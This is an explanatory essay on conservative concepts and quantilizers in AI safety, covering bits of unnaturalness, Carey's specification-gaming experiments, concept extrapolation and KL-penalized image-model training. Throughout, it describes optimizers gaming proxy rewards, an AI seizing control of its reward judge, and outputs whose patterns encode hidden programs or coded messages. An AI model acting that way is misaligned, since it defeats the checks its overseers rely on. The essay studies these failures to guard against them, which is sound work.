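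The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) suggested that the AI should consider many hypotheses about what a burrito is, then make the thing most likely to be one, rather than the most burrito-like thing possible. Yudkowsky replied that a search for certainty could also go to extremes. If the training burritos were fresh and the rejected ones stale, the AI might remove every trace of staleness and keep going in that direction. Or it might find a strange object whose appearance makes people completely sure that it is a burrito.

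In another comment, Christiano (2016) argued that designers may not need to build in conservatism. If a reliable judge rewards the AI for real burritos, and the AI can learn which things are definitely burritos, it can earn the reward by making only those. Yudkowsky asked whether the judge would recognize poisons its builders had never heard of, and whether the AI could seize control of the reward. Christiano thought the judge might need to be only modestly more powerful than the AI. A judge that inspects a random 1% of the burritos can use 50 times the resources on each inspection that the AI uses to make a burrito, and still increase the total by only half. But most burritos would go uninspected, so the scheme suits cases where people can survive and correct mistakes.

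### Bits of unnaturalness

In the forum post *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, Jessica Taylor replaces the yes-or-no boundary with a comparison between two processes. Let $b(x)$ be the probability that the natural process, such as ordinary cooking, produces a particular burrito $x$. Let $d(x)$ be the probability that the AI's process produces it. The new process has this many bits of unnaturalness:

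$$k=\log_2\max_x\frac{d(x)}{b(x)}$$

So no burrito is more than $2^k$ times as likely under the new process as under the natural one. Now let $c(x)$ be any cost that is never negative. The expected cost of the new process is

$$E_d[c]=\sum_x d(x)\,c(x)\;\le\;\sum_x 2^k\,b(x)\,c(x)=2^k\,E_b[c]$$

With three bits, the expected cost is at most eight times the natural cost. If one ordinary burrito in a million is poisonous, at most eight in a million of the AI's burritos will be. The designers don't have to know which poison to look for, because the bound holds for every cost function. At 20 bits, however, the bound is about a million times the natural rate, so it no longer rules out a process that poisons every burrito.

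This bound also holds for best-of-$n$ selection if the candidates come from the natural process. A design can win only if it is among the $n$ candidates, so selection raises its probability by a factor of at most $n$. In the earlier example, where one design in 1,000 fools the detector, the chance that the winner of 100 candidates fools it is 9.5%, just under the bound of 10%.

A machine that samples from the natural distribution of burritos can be dangerous even if it leaves out only the burritos it can't make. Suppose it can make only one in a billion natural burritos. Restricting the distribution to those burritos adds about 30 bits. In Taylor's worst case, all of them contain dangerous nanomachines, so the machine is certain to make a dangerous burrito.

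### Quantilizers

Taylor later used the same bound to design an agent that chooses among actions. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by MIRI, the AI research institute where Taylor worked, calls the agent a quantilizer. The agent starts with a trusted distribution over actions, which might reflect how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of the distribution.

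When the agent samples only from a fraction $q$ of the trusted distribution, each action in that fraction becomes $1/q$ times as likely as before, and the others become impossible. The expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times that of the trusted distribution. With $q=1/8$, this factor is eight, which corresponds to three bits of unnaturalness.

Taylor also shows that no other agent with the same cost guarantee achieves higher expected utility. All the cost might lie in a single action, so the guarantee forbids making any action more than $1/q$ times as likely. The best strategy is therefore to raise the probabilities of the highest-ranked actions to that limit until the total reaches one, which is what a quantilizer does.

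The next table applies this to the flawed detector, assuming again that the bad designs outscore all the good ones.

| How the machine chooses a design | Probability of a bad design |
|---|---|
| At random from the trusted distribution | 0.1% |
| At random from the top 10% | 1% |
| At random from the top 1% | 10% |
| At random from the top 0.1% | 100% |
| The highest score | 100% |

A quantilizer limits the damage from the detector's errors but doesn't correct the detector. This protection depends on the trusted distribution containing few bad designs.

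MIRI considers the objection that an agent looking for a merely good action might build a maximizer. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if building one is very rare in the trusted distribution. For the same reason, a quantilizer tasked with reducing cancer rates is less likely to do it by increasing deaths from another disease.

### When the cost guarantee is not enough

Limiting an agent's expected cost does not limit how much value it can lose. Suppose ordinary actions gain 101 points half the time and lose 100 points half the time, for an average gain of half a point. A process with only one bit of unnaturalness could take only the losing actions. Its expected cost would only double, from 50 to 100, but its average result would fall to a loss of 100. Taylor's post raises this problem for butterfly effects, in which even making a burrito might change history for better or worse.

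Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when quantilizers give the best guarantee. The agent sees a proxy reward $U$, while its true performance is $U+I$, where $I$ covers everything the proxy leaves out. Demonstrations show the agent how people act. Suppose that $I$ is never positive, so the proxy never underestimates performance, and that $I$ averages at least $-k$ over the demonstrations. Here $k$ is a cost, not a number of bits. A quantilizer's expected performance is then at least

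$$E[U]-\frac{k}{q}$$

where the average is over the actions the quantilizer may choose. If $I$ can instead be arbitrarily high or low, large hidden gains can mask large hidden losses in the average, and only plain imitation of the demonstrations has any guarantee. If hidden gains have no limit but hidden losses do, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimization.

Carey tested the method in three simulated tasks. In the first, a car had to get out of a valley, but the proxy rewarded it for being farther to the right. In the second, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which the designer disapproved of scoring points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three, agents that optimized the proxy exploited it, and the quantilizers performed better.

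The comparison with imitating all the demonstrations was less encouraging. In the hopping task, a quantilizer that imitated the top 1% of demonstrations did much better, but those that imitated larger fractions gained little. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the car task and in pinball, the only task in which the guarantee applied. Small samples may partly explain this, since the top 1% contained about 38 demonstrations for hopping but would have contained only nine for the car and four for pinball.

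### Harmless changes, many samples and loopholes

A bound on unnaturalness can stop useful changes as well as dangerous ones. Suppose one paperclip in 1,000 is red, and a factory switches to making only red ones. This adds about ten bits of unnaturalness, so the bound allows the expected harm to rise 1,000-fold, although the colour is harmless. Taylor notes that every new way of making burritos will produce some that the old ways were unlikely to produce. An AI with a strict limit might be unable to do anything new, and nobody has a clear rule for deciding which changes are safe.

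Bits also add up over many samples. Ten independent clips with three bits each form a sequence with 30 bits, which raises the limit on harm from a factor of eight to about a billion. The eightfold limit still holds if the total harm is just the sum of the harm from each clip, but harm can also come from a pattern across clips. A machine that chooses between two equally common lengths uses only one bit per clip, but the lengths of a million clips could encode a computer program.

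*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to long series of decisions. It replaces the general measure of harm with an unknown penalty in the reward, which amounts to assuming that the harms from separate decisions are independent. This makes the problem much easier to handle, but excludes harm that comes from a pattern across decisions, such as a coded message. Limiting how unusual each clip is also doesn't stop a machine from making a trillion ordinary ones, so a cautious designer would compare whole plans, including how many clips they produce, with what people normally do.

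An optimizer may also exploit the definition of naturalness. *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples* (Armstrong, 2017) describes a burst of gamma rays that raises the level of carbon-14 in food. An AI learns from burritos made at that time and concludes that real burritos are slightly radioactive. By the time it makes its own, the radiation has faded, and no ordinary burrito fits what it learned. Some of the examples contained bits of tin foil, so the AI has also learned that burritos may contain metal. It can therefore raise the measured naturalness of its burritos by filling them with nanomachines that remove ordinary carbon.

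Taylor objected that burritos full of nanomachines would be very unnatural. Armstrong agreed and conceded that a better example might exist, but replied that the learned distribution only makes such burritos unlikely, while it rules out ordinary ones completely. The case is far-fetched, but the same problem could arise with any accidental feature that all the examples share, if only a strange method can reproduce it.

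Small objects are a more relevant loophole for paperclips. Taylor considers searching for a small set of possible burritos that contains all the examples, but warns that this would favour simple objects. If we measure a set by how many arrangements of atoms it contains, a 20-nanometre clip has far fewer arrangements than a three-centimetre one, so adding every possible clip of that size to the concept would hardly enlarge it. A commenter on Taylor's post observed that choosing the single most probable object has a similar result, because the most probable burrito under almost any distribution would be small, cold and crystalline. Sampling from the distribution avoids this because a typical burrito is warm and disordered.

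Arbital concedes that even a fairly simple, conservative concept could include dangerous objects, and that a powerful search might find them. One could respond by treating an object as unfamiliar if it is the only one in the concept with some property the search selects for. But every object the AI plans to make is special in at least one way, because the AI planned it.

### Extending a concept when its features come apart

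Conservative concepts are meant to keep an AI away from new cases, while concept extrapolation is meant to extend the concept to them. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Armstrong describes pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" on them and unsmiling people with "sad". These pictures leave it unclear whether the AI's goal concerns faces or words. If the AI later sees smiling people with "sad" on them, the expressions and words no longer match, and it should generate a separate candidate goal for each.

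Even simple data contain many candidate features. If every training picture shows either two zeros or two ones, one above the other, people see two features, the upper digit and the lower one. A computer could equally use the left curve of the upper zero, or hundreds of other fragments. Armstrong says that unlabelled pictures reveal which features matter by showing which ones vary separately. Office paperclips all have loops and are all several centimetres long, so a machine trained on them could detect the ambiguity in its concept only once it had encountered or generated a speck with loops.

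Armstrong suggests that the AI could then act cautiously across the candidates. It might give each one diminishing returns, for example by adding up the logarithms of their scores. People disagree about how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but Armstrong points out that most of their answers lead to a world that has both people and art. He calls this method a placeholder, and a paperclip example shows why. Suppose one candidate counts all clip-shaped objects and another counts clips that can hold paper. The machine maximizes

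$$\log N_{\text{shape}}+\log N_{\text{holds paper}}$$

If the optimizer can make either specks or ordinary clips, it will use almost exactly half of its steel for specks. This is much better than using all of it, but the users still lose that half. Counting only objects that qualify under every candidate would exclude the specks, but also the new device that holds paper.

Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objects that candidates can be direct opposites. Someone who has always wanted a high bank balance might want it to stay high, or might want it to be low once an unrelated computer record reaches a certain length. No action satisfies both. Armstrong replies that nothing in the person's behaviour supports a sudden reversal. People would also say they don't want their values to reverse like that, which the AI can use as evidence. Armstrong agrees that caution doesn't work well with directly opposed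 goals, but thinks it is harder to get the right goal onto the list of candidates. If every candidate for "paperclip" omits the ability to hold paper, caution won't keep out the specks.

The best-known test uses CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always at the far right during training. Agents often learn to run right and ignore the coin when somebody moves it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) report in *CoinRun* that their agent, ACE, solves this problem without new information about rewards. According to Fortune (2023), ACE compared going to the lower right with getting the coin, and needed 50 examples with the coin in different places to settle on the coin. Armstrong, whose company developed ACE, said it made good progress with half as many.

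This is encouraging because the agent recovered a goal that its training had left ambiguous. But moving the coin shows only that the two goals differ, not which one the designers want, so the method must favour the coin for some other reason, which might not apply to paperclips. One candidate goal in the game also involved a familiar object, and no optimizer in the test could invent new kinds of coin.

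### Penalties in image models

Developers of image models already use a softer version of these ideas. They reward a model for high-scoring pictures but subtract a penalty when it departs from a reference model, usually its original version:

$$E[R]-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $R$ is the proxy reward, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model $\pi$ and the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 to draw readable text and, separately, to draw the right objects in the right numbers and positions. They also measured the results with other scores, including the preference score HPSv3, which they did not use in training.

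| Task | Training | Target score | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| Text | No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.4 |
| Text | Penalty, $\beta=0.01$ | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| Text | GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 |
| Objects | None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| Objects | No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| Objects | Penalty, $\beta=0.01$ | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| Objects | GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

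Without the penalty, the models did well on their targets, but their pictures became less appealing and more alike. With it, they improved less on the targets, but their pictures kept roughly their original variety and their HPSv3 scores rose slightly. The penalty helped in both tasks, although SEIKO's earlier collapse shows that such a penalty doesn't always prevent failure.

One reason is that the divergence is an average, so it gives a weaker guarantee than Taylor's bound. Suppose training raises the probability of a disastrous picture from one in a billion to one in a thousand, and leaves the relative probabilities of all other pictures unchanged. The disaster is now a million times as likely, which is about 20 bits of unnaturalness. But the divergence is only about 0.013 nats, so the penalty would barely increase.

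GARDO, the researchers' own method, applies the penalty to only about 10% of pictures, those whose proxy score is suspiciously high compared with the scores from two other reward models. It also gives extra weight to good pictures that differ from the rest, and regularly replaces the reference model with the current one. In the table, GARDO matched the unpenalized model's target scores and avoided most of the damage, though HPSv3 still fell below its original level on the object task. He and colleagues also report good results on Aesthetic Score and ImageReward, but these measures are less independent because GARDO uses the same two models to decide which pictures to penalize.

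Replacing the reference model makes it easier to drift far from the original over time. If each reference allows three bits of unnaturalness, ten replacements could allow 30 bits in total. The machine that evaluated new clips against the current ones drifted in the same way. GARDO doesn't impose a strict limit of this kind, but a model that stays close to each new reference can still end up far from the original.

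Another experiment tested whether the penalty blocks desirable novelty. The researchers trained models to draw between one and nine objects, then asked for ten. The original model drew ten only 1% of the time.

| Training | Success on trained counts | Success with ten objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 1% |
| Strong penalty, $\beta=0.04$ | 41% | 9% |
| Weak penalty, $\beta=0.01$ | 56% | 27% |
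| No penalty | 77% | 28% |
| GARDO | 77% | 38% |

The strong penalty prevented most of the improvement on ten objects. The weak one preserved almost all of it but slowed learning on the trained counts. So staying fairly close to a reference model doesn't always rule out new abilities. Ten is only one more than nine, though, and anyone can count ten objects, while it is harder to tell whether an unfamiliar fastener is an improvement.

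### Copied clips and new fasteners

Theories of artifact kinds give some support to copying familiar clips, because the copies keep the lineage and function of the originals and can meet the conditions set by Millikan, Elder and Thomasson. Conservative planning matters as well as conservative concepts, because in these theories an object's kind depends partly on how the object came to exist.

Keeping an optimizer close to familiar cases would also have made it hard to invent the paperclip. When clerks fastened papers with pins, a machine that learned from the fasteners on their desks would have assigned almost no probability to a double loop of wire, so it would have gone on making pins. A machine that learns from today's fasteners would likewise assign almost no probability to a new device that holds paper.

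Designers could allow for a paperclip with an unfamiliar shape by comparing objects by what they do instead of how they look. A device that holds ten sheets and comes off cleanly would then count as ordinary. But staples hold paper too, and so would a clip with razor-sharp edges or a poisonous coating. An optimizer can set any property that the designers leave out of the comparison to whatever value best serves its objective.

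Arbital's suggestion of flagging unfamiliar steps is more promising here. The machine could go on making ordinary clips, build a few prototypes of the new device and let office workers try them. If they liked the device, the designers could add it to the trusted distribution. This would move the reference, but only after people had used the device, much as buyers tested each new clip in the nineteenth century. The machine would still choose which prototypes to show the workers, and if it chose the ones most likely to win approval, their approval would become another proxy.
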